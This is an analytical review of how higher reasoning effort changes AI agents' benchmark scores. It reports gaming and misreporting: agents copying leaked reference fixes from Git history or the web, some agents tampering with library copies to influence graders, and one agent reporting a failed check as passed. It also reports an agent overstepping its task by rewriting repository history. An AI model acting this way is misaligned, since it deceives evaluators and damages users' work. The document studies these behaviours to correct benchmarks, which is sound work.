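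Tau-bench Airline is still the most suspicious case. Of the four models tested there at two settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini did worse with more reasoning, and Claude Opus 4 (which isn't among the 36 comparisons) scored 44% either way. The two Claude models that did worse also cost less with reasoning on, which suggests they took fewer or shorter steps. Opus 4.1 went from $180 to $140, while Opus 4 stayed at about $150. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only single runs for most of their evaluations, so repeating these 50 tasks several times would be a cheap way to check whether the drops are real.

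Higher effort also had mixed effects on web research. On FutureSearch's benchmark in early 2026, it lowered GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Flash's scores but raised Claude Opus 4.6's. Mühlbacher noticed that at low effort, Opus 4.6 seemed to ignore instructions to reason thoroughly, so it may have had more to gain from higher effort.

### Lost tasks

A lost task is one that an agent solves at a lower effort level and fails at a higher one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, all eight models that Sun and colleagues tested lost at least one task between their lowest and highest effort levels. Some lost tasks will appear even when more effort raises the chance of success on every task, so they don't by themselves show that the extra reasoning caused those failures.

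Let p be the chance of solving a task at the lower level and q the chance at the higher level. With one run at each, the chance of losing the task is

p(1 − q),

and the chance of gaining it is q(1 − p). Suppose that effort raises an agent's chance from 70% to 80% on each of 89 tasks. We should then expect about 21 gained tasks and 12 lost ones. A user who looked only at the 12 would see a dozen cases of harm, although more effort had harmed nothing.

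Repeated runs only partly help to separate real losses from chance. On DeepSWE, which had four runs per task at each level, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 from high to xhigh, counting a task as solved if at least one run succeeded. The McNemar test gives p of about 0.36, meaning that two equally good levels would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such reversals persist "at rates comparable to chance", and they call them observed reversals rather than systematic decreases. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved". This is true, but a second run at the lower effort would also fail on some of those tasks.

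Counting a task as solved if at least one of four runs succeeds makes hard tasks look especially unstable. An agent with a 16% chance of success on each run will solve the task at least once in four runs about half the time. If that chance is the same at two effort levels, the task still has about a 25% chance of appearing as a loss between them and the same chance of appearing as a gain.

A better sign of real harm is a task that the agent solves in all four runs at one effort level and in none at the next. If effort made no difference, the chance of seeing this pattern on any one task would be at most 1 in 256. We should therefore expect fewer than one such task among DeepSWE's 113, even if the agent had a 50% chance of solving each one. Three or four would be good evidence that higher effort caused some of the failures, and the trajectories for those tasks would be worth reading.

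Kimi K3 has the largest drop between two reasoning levels on Terminal-Bench, from 72 tasks solved at high effort to 65 at max. The drop would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if max effort solved at most one task that high effort failed. That seems unlikely given another result in the same study. Kimi K3 solved 69 tasks at low effort, and 75 when each failed low-effort run was followed by a max-effort run. If these figures come from the same runs, max effort solved 6 tasks that low effort failed and failed 10 that low effort solved, which gives a p-value of about 0.45.

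Score drops are also uncommon on this benchmark. Across the eight models, the score rose on 14 of the 20 steps from one reasoning level to the next higher one, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 3. The steps aren't independent, since a lucky run at a middle level produces both a rise and a drop. But if effort had no effect on scores, we would expect about as many drops as rises.

### Environments that don't wait

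An agent on Terminal-Bench can think for several minutes without its files changing, as long as it stays within the time limit. In a live game, the situation may change while the agent thinks. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested agents on the online battle game *League of Legends*, where each player controls one character. The agent sees screenshots, acts through the mouse and keyboard, and can't pause the game. Each of the 36 tasks has a time budget of 5 to 20 minutes and a limit of 100 model responses. Two experienced human players showed that all 36 tasks are possible.

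In a typical task, the agent must reach level 6, learn a particular ability and increase its character's health by a set amount within nine minutes. Yu ran each of three models once per task at each effort level. The table shows how many tasks they completed, the average share of a task's requirements they met, and how quickly they responded.

| Model | Effort | Tasks completed | Requirements met | Seconds per response | Responses per run |
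|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 9 of 36 | 37.7% | 7.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 9 | 40.3% | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 6 | 33.7% | 16.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 5 | 32.1% | 8.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 4 | 31.3% | 11.4 | 33.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 4 | 24.0% | 10.3 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | low | 2 | 22.2% | 2.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | medium | 1 | 20.0% | 3.1 | 91.9 |
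| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | high | 0 | 18.1% | 4.7 | 77.0 |

Slower responses are the likely cause of Astra's lower score at higher effort. An agent that takes 7.5 seconds per response could look at the screen about 80 times in a ten-minute task, if responses took up all the time. At 16.7 seconds, it could look about 36 times, and each action would be based on an older view of the screen. At high effort, Astra ran out of time in 23 of the 36 tasks.

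In one medium-effort run, the game changed while Astra waited for a slow reply. Astra had to kill a monster and then destroy a turret, and it asked the model for its next move while its character was fighting. The reply took 145 seconds. In the meantime, the character killed the monster and died, and by the next screenshot an inactivity warning covered part of the screen. Astra's planned click landed inside the warning. The delay was extreme and may have come partly from the network or the service, since Yu's response times include both.

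The other two models fit the explanation less well. GPT-6.1 Sol responded faster at high effort than at medium, yet met fewer of the requirements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the fastest of the three and the least successful, and in a recorded example it used its extra turns clicking in the wrong places. Yu therefore says the results don't isolate a causal effect of delay.

The counts are also too small to establish the reversal. Astra completed three fewer tasks at high effort than at low. Even if it lost exactly three and gained none, p would be 0.25. Together, the three models completed 16 tasks at low effort, 14 at medium and 10 at high, and the share of requirements met fell from low to high for every model. The direction is consistent, but the data come from only three models attempting the same 36 tasks once per level.

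A direct test would repeat the comparison with the game paused whenever the model is thinking. If high effort won with the pauses and lost without them, delay would be the cause. If it still lost, the cause would be the extra reasoning itself. Until someone runs this test, slow replies are the best explanation for Astra's lower score, but not a proven one.

### Unrequested changes and mistaken checks

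An agent can also fail by doing more than the task asked. Sun and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task, `sanitize-git-repo`, in which the agent has to clean up a code repository. At max effort, GLM-5.2 also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit that the grader required it to preserve. At a lower effort level, it left the history alone and passed.

The run deserved to fail, since a customer who asked for a clean-up might be very unhappy to lose part of the project's history. More effort could plausibly make such failures more common, because an agent that takes more steps has more chances to change something it should have left alone. But this example doesn't show how often that happens. It has only one run at each effort level, and the researchers chose it because the result reversed.

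In another case, `dna-insert`, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run checked its answer against a numerical constraint and reported that the answer satisfied it, but the grader found that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. Extra checking can't help an agent that has misunderstood the requirement, and a successful check may make it more likely to stop. To tell whether the higher effort caused the failure or it was chance, a tester would have to repeat the task at both effort levels and count how many runs make the same mistake.

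Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on classifying autism from brain scans fell to zero at high effort, but the one-hour limit makes this result hard to interpret. Three runs per level are also too few to be confident in the drop, since an exact test would give a p-value of 0.1 even if every medium-effort run beat every high-effort run.

### From no reasoning to low effort

Only one drop on Terminal-Bench is clearly too large to attribute to chance, and it is between reasoning off and low effort rather than between two reasoning levels. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 67 of the 89 tasks with reasoning off and 51 at low effort, a net loss of 16. It failed 22 tasks with reasoning off, so it could have gained at most 22 at low effort. In the least significant case, with 38 losses and 22 gains, the p-value would be about 0.05. With a more typical split of 21 losses and 5 gains, it would be about 0.003.

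Switching from no reasoning to low effort had mixed effects on other models. Inkling solved 10 fewer tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 8 fewer, while the three GPT-5.6 models each solved 4 to 9 more.

The order of the labels may be misleading for Sonnet 5, because the effort parameter still works when thinking is off and defaults to high. If Sun and colleagues disabled thinking and left the effort parameter at its default, their "none" runs were high-effort runs without thinking. Moving to low would then have turned thinking on while also telling the model to make fewer tool calls and do less work. The fall in score would be real, but more effort would not be the cause. Running Sonnet 5 with thinking off at both low and high effort would settle the question.

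Another possibility is that an agent without hidden reasoning makes up for it by taking more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. More steps give the agent more feedback from the environment, which may help some models more than a short period of thought. This can't be the whole explanation, because Luna solved nine fewer Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off than at low effort.

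## What agents do differently at higher effort

At higher effort settings, agents tend to look up existing solutions and check their work more often, and to attempt more ambitious changes. Some also work longer. Looking up solutions can raise a score without any improvement in problem solving, and it seems to explain much of the gain from higher effort on SWE-bench Pro.

### Answer leakage on SWE-bench Pro

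SWE-bench Pro tasks are based on changes that a project's developers have already made. The agent gets the code from before the change and has to write its own fix. But the original task environments also contained the project's Git history, including commits (saved changes) made after that point. An agent could list these later commits, find the reference fix and copy it. Testers call this kind of flaw answer leakage.

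Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the developers' reference fix on 7 of 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and 33 (75.0%) at xhigh. They describe two of its runs on a task from the Open Library project. With reasoning off, Sol fixed the code using the issue text and the repository. At xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the repository's history and found the developers' fix. It overwrote its own file with theirs, ran their tests and confirmed that the two files matched byte for byte. Both runs passed.

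Longer runs give an agent more chances to come across the history, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. On the tasks Sol solved at every level, it made about twice as many model calls at xhigh as at low. If every call were equally likely to lead to the fix, the share of 15.9% at low would grow to only

1 − (1 − 0.159)² ≈ 29%

at xhigh. This is a rough estimate, but it is far below 75%, so Sol was apparently also more inclined to look.

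Sun and colleagues then built a corrected version of the benchmark. They removed the original history and blocked all network access except to approved package registries, from which agents download software libraries. Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. It failed eight tasks that it had solved before and solved no new ones (p = 0.008). All eight models scored lower at their highest effort level, by 11 to 30 points, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them individually.

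For Claude Sonnet 5, the correction removed the whole upward curve.

| Claude Sonnet 5, tasks solved | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-bench Pro | 59.1% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 61.4% | 79.5% |
| Corrected SWE-bench Pro | 50.0% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% |

Sonnet 5 solved 11 more tasks at xhigh than at low in the original environment, but three fewer in the corrected one. The corrected curve doesn't show that effort is useless or harmful, because there are only 44 tasks, each worth 2.3 points. If 15 outcomes changed between low and xhigh, for example, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −24 to +10 points.

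The other models' results are less extreme. The next table compares the gain from the lowest to the highest reasoning level in both environments, calculated from the published scores.

| Model and levels | Gain in original, points | Gain in corrected, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low to xhigh | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low to xhigh | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low to xhigh | +15.9 | 0.0 |
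| Claude Sonnet 5, low to xhigh | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2, high to max | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling, low to max | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3, low to max | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low to max | +25.0 | +18.2 |
| Average | +25.9 | +8.2 |

Correcting for the leak shrank the gain from higher effort for every model, by about two thirds on average. The correction lowered scores by an average of about 2 points at the lowest reasoning level and 20 at the highest. The leak had therefore made higher effort look much more valuable than it was on these tasks.

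### Why the corrected scores may be too low

Even with the leak closed, the score is an imperfect measure of ability. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or retired 480 of them. In 141 tasks, the main defect was that the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never mentioned. A copied reference fix passes such tests, but an agent's own reasonable solution may fail them. Some of the successes lost when the leak was closed may therefore have been on tasks that an agent had little chance of passing without copying the fix.

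With the leak closed, Sol solved 95.5% of the 642 tasks in the new version and Sonnet 5 solved 93.2%, both at xhigh. On the corrected version of the old benchmark, they had solved 59.1% and 50.0%. The harnesses and limits also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the repairs.

The $5 limit per run may also have lowered some of the corrected scores. Sol, Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 were the only models that gained nothing from effort after the correction. Sun and colleagues also spent the most on these three for SWE-bench Pro, between $805 and $1,143 each, and no more than $416 on any other model. An agent that copies a fix can stop early, but one that has to work it out may exceed the limit. I suspect the limit flattened the corrected curves of the expensive models. Counting the runs that passed the tests but cost more than $5 would show whether it did.

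Dan and colleagues ran each system at a single effort level, so their results don't include an effort curve for the repaired tasks. The strongest models leave little headroom for measuring one. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the full set at xhigh and 98.0% of its 51 hardest tasks.

### Leakage in Cursor's tests

The correction by Sun and colleagues followed an analysis published in June 2026 by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor had an AI agent audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw each problem and trajectory but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the trajectories, Opus found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history.

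Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. When Cursor closed both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If Opus had needed the leak every time it used it, the score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without help. Dan and colleagues found that another frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The share of runs that read the answer is therefore a poor estimate of how much a score is inflated, and testers have to rerun the tasks with the leak closed to measure the inflation.

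Cursor also published scores by effort level on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. In Cursor's strict harness, the agent had no access to the original history or the open web.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 79.5% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| Strict harness | 74.4% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 80.7% | 82.0% |

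Here the strict score still rises at every step, but it gains 7.7 points from low to max, about a third less than the standard score's 11.7. The gains differ most from high to max, where the standard score rises by 8.1 points and the strict score by only 2.8. Under strict scoring, Claude Opus 4.7's gain shrinks much less, from 8.9 points to 7.8. Jain gives no margins of error, so the smaller steps could be noise.

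How much a leak matters also depends on the prompt and the harness. Jain reports a difference of less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the future history alone lowered the same model's score from 57.45% to 50.58%. The leak helped two Qwen models far more when the system prompt told them to inspect the Git history, and Cursor saw more attempts when it told agents to keep working without stopping. Testers therefore can't correct a score by subtracting the effect measured in someone else's study.

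### How to check for leaked answers

The easiest first step is to search the saved trajectories for commands that show later commits and for requests to GitHub and similar sites. A language model can read the rest and flag suspicious runs for a person to review. The AI company Poolside did both for its own models, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). In an effort sweep, the tester should count the cases at each level separately, because a leak that agents use more often at xhigh distorts the score gap between effort levels as well as the scores themselves.

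A large gain on only one benchmark is another warning sign. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how Laguna M.1 improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend during training. It reached about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly, and the team found that the model was exploiting a flaw.

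The next step is to remove the answer, and deleting the history is not enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in an audit of another set of coding tasks after such a clean-up, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. On the corrected SWE-bench Pro, Sol also tried to find the answer online, on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the network restrictions rejected these attempts. The tester should therefore block the web too, while making sure that the agent still has the libraries it needs.

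The grader can also be a weak point. When Dan and colleagues blocked network access, some agents edited the stored copies of software libraries in their environment or served a fabricated version of one. The original harness ran its tests in the same environment, so these changes could affect the grade without appearing in the agent's fix. The researchers now apply the fix to a fresh copy of the task and run the tests there.

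After making these changes, the tester should rerun the lowest effort level as well as the highest. Otherwise, the low-effort score may still partly reflect copying, while the high-effort score would not.

In ordinary work, using a published fix is often sensible, and some benchmarks deliberately test how well agents use what they can find. But on a debugging benchmark, copying the answer shouldn't earn the same credit as working it out.

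### More self-checking

In the Open Library run, Sol used the reference fix partly to check its own work. Sun and colleagues found that checking was the behaviour that changed most between the lowest and highest reasoning levels. They had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in trajectories from 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 tasks from the corrected SWE-bench Pro. They counted a step as checking if the agent was planning a check, running one, or confirming that the actual result matched the expected one.

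On the corrected SWE-bench Pro, all eight models checked more at the higher effort level, both on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

Much of this extra checking evidently didn't change the outcome. But we can't conclude that checking never helps, because both groups contain only tasks whose outcome stayed the same, which excludes any task where a check exposed a bug and turned a failure into a success. It would be more informative to read the trajectories of tasks that the agent failed at low effort and solved at high effort, and count how often a check revealed an error that the agent then fixed.

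An agent's check can also miss what the grader tests, as Sol's did in the `dna-insert` run, so testers should never score a run by the agent's own report of success.

### More ambitious changes

Higher effort can also lead an agent to try a different kind of solution. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve the training algorithms in ten AI research repositories, with four hours and one graphics processor (GPU) for each. An agent could test its ideas on a substitute measure that took less computing. A separate program, which the agent couldn't access, then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and determined the final score. On the common scale used for all ten repositories, 0.1 matches the repository's original algorithm and 1.0 is the best possible result.

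The researchers tested 29 combinations of model, harness and effort level once on each task, for 290 runs in total. Another language model then classified the submitted changes. Some changed only training settings, such as the training length or the learning rate (the size of each update to the model). Others changed how the model learns, for example by giving it a different objective or different data.

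| | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions that changed how the model learns | 8% | 39% | 33% | 49% | 65% | 64% |
| Mean score, GPT-5.6 models only | 0.094 | 0.129 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.204 |

Only the three GPT-5.6 models ran with reasoning off; the later columns in the first row also include Claude models. Across all systems, the mean score rose from 0.094 at the lowest setting to 0.196 at the highest. Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

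Chi and colleagues conclude that higher effort improves scores mostly by making agents more willing to attempt such changes. Their data support a weaker claim. If each such change added 0.100 to the score, raising their share from 8% to 64% would add 0.56 × 0.100 = 0.056, a little over half of the observed gain of 0.102. That estimate may be too high because, as they acknowledge, the stronger systems attempted these changes more often and might have scored higher anyway. Part of the remaining gain came from fewer failed runs. Of the 19 runs that scored zero because they produced no usable model, 12 were at the two lowest effort levels and only two at the two highest.

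The result also depends heavily on one task, training a model by trial and error to solve board puzzles, which accounts for more than half of the GPT-5.6 models' gain from no reasoning to max. The agents with perfect scores had changed method, replacing trial and error with examples of the best moves. But Sol's scores on the task, from low to max, were 0.873, 0, 1.000, 0.511 and 1.000. With one run per level, it is hard to say how much of that pattern is due to effort. Without this task, the GPT-5.6 average still rises from 0.097 with no reasoning to 0.153 at max.

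Claude Opus 5 had its best average score, 0.288, at medium effort, compared with 0.272 at low and 0.225 at max.

### When the agent stops

On very long tasks, the result may depend on when the agent decides it has finished. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six AI development tasks but compared effort levels on only one. The agent had 12 hours and four GPUs to build software that serves a large language model to many users. The score was the simulated income per GPU-hour, and SGLang, a widely developed program for this purpose, earned $8.18. The comparison covered ten runs, one by each of two agents at each of five effort levels.

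Claude Opus 5.5 earned $11.07 at medium, $7.31 at high and $11.52 at max. It also beat SGLang at xhigh but not at low. It was told to use the full 12 hours, but its four runs below max stopped early, after 3.8 hours at low, 9.4 at medium, 7.2 at high and 10.9 at xhigh. Among these four, longer runs earned more. Higher effort increased the thinking in each model call, from 477 tokens at low to 722 at xhigh, but the high-effort run ended sooner than the medium one and lacked an important technique for generating text faster.

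Four runs are too few to show that working time matters more than effort level. Effort level predicts the order of their incomes almost as well as working time does, with only medium and high swapped. Causation could also run the other way, since an agent with a promising design has more reason to keep working.

GPT-6.1 Sol's earnings didn't track how long it worked. At every effort level except xhigh, it worked until minutes before the deadline, yet it earned $9.70 at max and between $1.55 and $6.29 at the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to design choices. For instance, only the max run sent out text as the model produced it instead of waiting for each response to be complete.

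To separate the effects of effort and working time, a tester could set the harness to restart any agent that stops early and tell it to continue until the deadline, at every effort level. Running each level several times would be expensive at 12 hours per run, but with only one run per level, a single good design idea can decide which level looks best.

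## Effort gaps compared with gaps between model generations

Someone who wants better results from an agent can raise its effort level or switch to a newer model. In published tests, the gain from raising effort has ranged from zero to more than twice the gain from a new model. Much of that spread comes from which effort levels the testers compared, so a comparison needs to define the levels it uses.

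### A ratio of the two gaps

Suppose two models from the same line attempt the same tasks in the same harness, each at a lower and a higher effort level with the same names. Let O be the older model's score and N the newer one's. The newer model's effort gap is N_high − N_low, and the generation gap at the higher level is N_high − O_high. Dividing the first by the second gives

ratio = (N_high − N_low) / (N_high − O_high).

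Here "low" and "high" are whichever two effort levels the tester chose. A ratio of 0.5 means that going from low to high effort changes the score half as much as going from one model generation to the next.

The effort gap is larger than the generation gap exactly when the older model at the higher effort (O_high) outscores the newer model at the lower effort (N_low), because both gaps are measured from N_high. The ratio can exceed 1 only in that case.

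Often nobody has run the newer model at the higher level. The older model's effort gap can then take its place:

ratio = (O_high − O_low) / (N_low − O_low).

This version usually gives a different number, but it exceeds 1 under the same condition because both differences now start from O_low. Both versions assume that the newer model scores higher at the same effort level.

How an effort gap compares with a generation gap depends heavily on which effort levels are used. Suppose an older model scores 60 at high effort, and a newer one scores 58 at low, 66 at medium and 70 at high. The generation gap at high effort is 10 points. The newer model gains 12 points from low to high, or 1.2 times that gap, but only 4 points from medium to high, or 0.4 times. Someone could use the same two models to argue that effort matters more than a new generation or that it matters less than half as much. On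 Argo-Bench, which simulates a food delivery company, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 27 points from low to xhigh but only 4 from high to xhigh, so a generation gap of 10 points would be much smaller than the first gain but larger than the second.

The ratio is also unreliable when the generation gap is close to zero. At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the older o3, both at high effort, on three parts of Tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark.

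| Tau2-bench | o3 | GPT-5 | Generation gap | Ratio if effort added 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.8% | 62.6% | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| Retail | 80.2% | 81.1% | +0.9 | 5.6 |
| Telecom | 58.2% | 96.7% | +38.5 | 0.13 |

The last column is hypothetical because OpenAI gives no scores at other effort levels. It shows why a ratio should always be reported with both gaps. An error bar on the ratio would also be hard to interpret here. It is simpler to compare the older model at the higher level with the newer model at the lower level, task by task, because that comparison determines whether the ratio is above 1.

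### The same name can mean fewer tokens

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3 scored 69.1%, both at high effort. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 also used 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls. For every 100 tokens and 100 tool calls of o3's, GPT-5 therefore used 78 and 55, which comes to

0.78 / 0.55 ≈ 1.4

times as many tokens per tool call. At the same named level, GPT-5 did less work in total but generated more text for each action it took.

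The generation gap of 5.8 points includes whatever GPT-5 gained from its prompt about verifying solutions. OpenAI says the same prompt did not help o3, so withholding it from o3 was probably fair. However, a user who runs GPT-5 without the prompt may see a smaller gap. Without GPT-5's scores at lower effort levels, we can't calculate the ratio between the effort gap and the generation gap. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model of the new generation, also outscored o3 in the announcement, with 71.0% at high effort.

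Matching effort levels by name can also mislead, because levels with the same name may use different numbers of tokens on different models. In its launch post for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that the model's default level, high, uses about as many tokens on coding tasks as Opus 4.7's default, with better results. But Opus 4.7 had two defaults, high in the API and xhigh in Claude Code, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the post which one it means. If it means the Claude Code default, high on Opus 4.8 uses about as many tokens on coding tasks as xhigh did on Opus 4.7.

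Comparing how many tokens two models use to reach the same score avoids relying on the names of their effort levels. Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with about a quarter of the output tokens. This comparison requires settings at which the two models score about the same, and there may be none if the generation gap is large.

### Two Claude releases with a ratio near 1

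At its highest effort level, Opus 4.5 scored 4.3 points above both its own medium-effort score and Sonnet 4.5's best score, so the ratio of the effort gap to the model gap is 1. Measuring from low effort would presumably widen the effort gap, but Anthropic gives no low-effort score in the text.

This comparison is weak evidence about the gap between generations, because the two models also belong to different tiers. Sonnet is Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, and Opus 4.5's direct predecessor was Opus 4.1. Part of the 4.3-point difference probably comes from Opus 4.5 being a larger model, not from newer training. Sonnet 4.5 also had no effort parameter, so the comparison uses its best score instead of a score at a matching effort level.

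The ratio is 1 because of how Anthropic reported the result. When a developer announces that its new model at a low setting matches the old model at its best, N_low equals O_high, so the two gaps must be equal. Developers make such announcements when the new model's scores happen to start about where the old model's ended, so a collection of them would make ratios near 1 look more common than they are.

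Opus 4.8 is a better case because it directly followed Opus 4.7 in the same line. In the system card's caption to a chart of SWE-bench Pro scores, Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 at minimum effort "matches" the peak of Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. A news item titled *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* cites the card for its headline but overstates the result. It changes "matches" to "outscores" and extends a comparison with one predecessor on one benchmark to "previous Claude models" and multiple benchmarks. The item also incorrectly says that Opus 4.8 added a fifth level above max. Opus 4.7 already had five levels, and max was the highest.

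Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, 4.9 points above Opus 4.7's 64.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*. If 64.3% was Opus 4.7's peak, Opus 4.8 scored about the same at low effort, and raising its effort from low to max also added about 4.9 points. Opus 4.8 peaked at xhigh and did about as well at max.

Leaked answers may have inflated that effort gap, as they did for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's tests. Anthropic describes SWE-bench Pro as free of public leakage, and its reported score is well below the 87.1% that Cursor measured on the benchmark when leaked answers were accessible, so Anthropic's setup may have been stricter. If some answers did leak, the true effort gap is probably smaller than 4.9 points. The effect on the generation gap is harder to estimate, because Opus 4.7 may also have looked up answers.

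The gap between the same two models also varies by benchmark. It was 3.7 points on DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 research questions that Anthropic ran at max effort. Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* reports a gap of 8.6 points on APEX-Agents, also at max effort. Comparing an effort chart from one benchmark with a headline table from another is therefore not valid, because the tasks differ. An effort gap of 4.9 points from a different set of tasks would be about 1.3 times the DeepSearchQA gap but only 0.6 times the APEX-Agents gap.

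### Robot navigation

The clearest case of model generation mattering more than effort comes from outside coding. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) tested language models on steering a simulated robot through 3D scans of real buildings. The agent receives a written route and can request images from the robot's front camera. It moves forward in 25 cm steps or turns by 15 degrees, and it succeeds if it chooses to stop within three metres of the route's end. All the models attempted the same 100 routes from the R2R-CE benchmark.

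The next table shows the second version of the ratio, which uses the older model's effort gap. Scores are percentages of routes completed. "Raised effort" means max for the Claude models and xhigh for GPT-5.5.

| Older and newer model | Harness | Older, default | Older, raised effort | Newer, default | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | Claude Agent SDK | 55.7 | 56 | 70.7 | 0.02 |
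| Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | Claude Agent SDK | 70.7 | 74 | 82.3 | 0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Claude Agent SDK | 68.3 | 78 | 83.0 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Codex | 45 | 50 | 56 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | mini-swe-agent | 52 | 50 | 60 | −0.25 |

In all five rows, the older model with more effort scored below the newer model at its default. Opus 5 scored 15.0 points higher than Opus 4.8, while max effort added 0.3 points to Opus 4.8's score and 3.3 to Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 gained 6 points from xhigh effort in Codex but lost 5 in mini-swe-agent, where xhigh also slightly lowered GPT-5.5's score. Across the eight model-harness pairings where the researchers raised the effort, the average gain was under 3 points.

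Among the changes from raising effort, only Fable 5's gain of 9.7 points is clearly larger than run-to-run variation would explain. The default scores of the Claude models are averages of three runs, but every score at raised effort comes from a single run. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically about 2.6 points. From run-to-run variation alone, the 95% margin is about ±6 points when comparing a single run with a three-run average and about ±7 points when comparing two single runs. GPT-5.6's opposite results in the two harnesses are compatible with xhigh having no effect in either. The generation gaps between three-run averages have a margin of about ±4 points, so the jumps of 11.6 to 15.0 points in the Claude rows are well outside it.

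The smallest effort gap in the table, 0.3 points for Opus 4.8, is probably an underestimate. Eight of the model's 100 runs at max effort timed out, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues counted them as failures. Of the 92 runs that finished, 56 succeeded, or 61%. If the other eight had succeeded at the same rate, the gain from max effort would have been about 5 points. Even if all eight had succeeded, Opus 4.8 would have scored 64, still below Opus 5's 70.7.

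These comparisons also cover only the upper part of the effort range for the Claude models. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 default to high, so going to max skips the steps from low to high, where many agents gain most. The Codex runs cover more of the range because GPT-5.6 ran at low by default and GPT-5.5 at medium. The 11-point generation gap between those defaults therefore compares different effort levels. At xhigh, where the level names match, GPT-5.6 led by 12 points. Its 6-point gain covers the range from low to xhigh. The first version of the ratio, with xhigh as the higher level for both models, would need a GPT-5.6 score at medium, the level where GPT-5.5 started, but nobody ran GPT-5.6 at that level.

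The newer models also used fewer tokens at default effort settings with the same name. Opus 5 averaged 9,200 output tokens per route, 43% fewer than Opus 4.8's 16,100, and Fable 5.1 used less than half as many as Fable 5. The newer models' improvement on this task therefore didn't come from more thinking at inference time, though thinking done during training may have contributed.

Extra reasoning may help little here because the agent often lacks information. The tool that moves the robot reports a step as completed even when the robot is pressed against a wall, so the agent has to notice that two images are the same. When the researchers reviewed 18 failed routes from one Opus 5.5 run, they found unreported blockages of this kind in ten. In 11 of the 18, the agent committed to the wrong doorway or landmark, or kept widening its search, without undoing its first choice. More effort could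 in principle fix that second problem. But the researchers ran this model only at its default effort, so the review can't show which failures would have remained with more effort.

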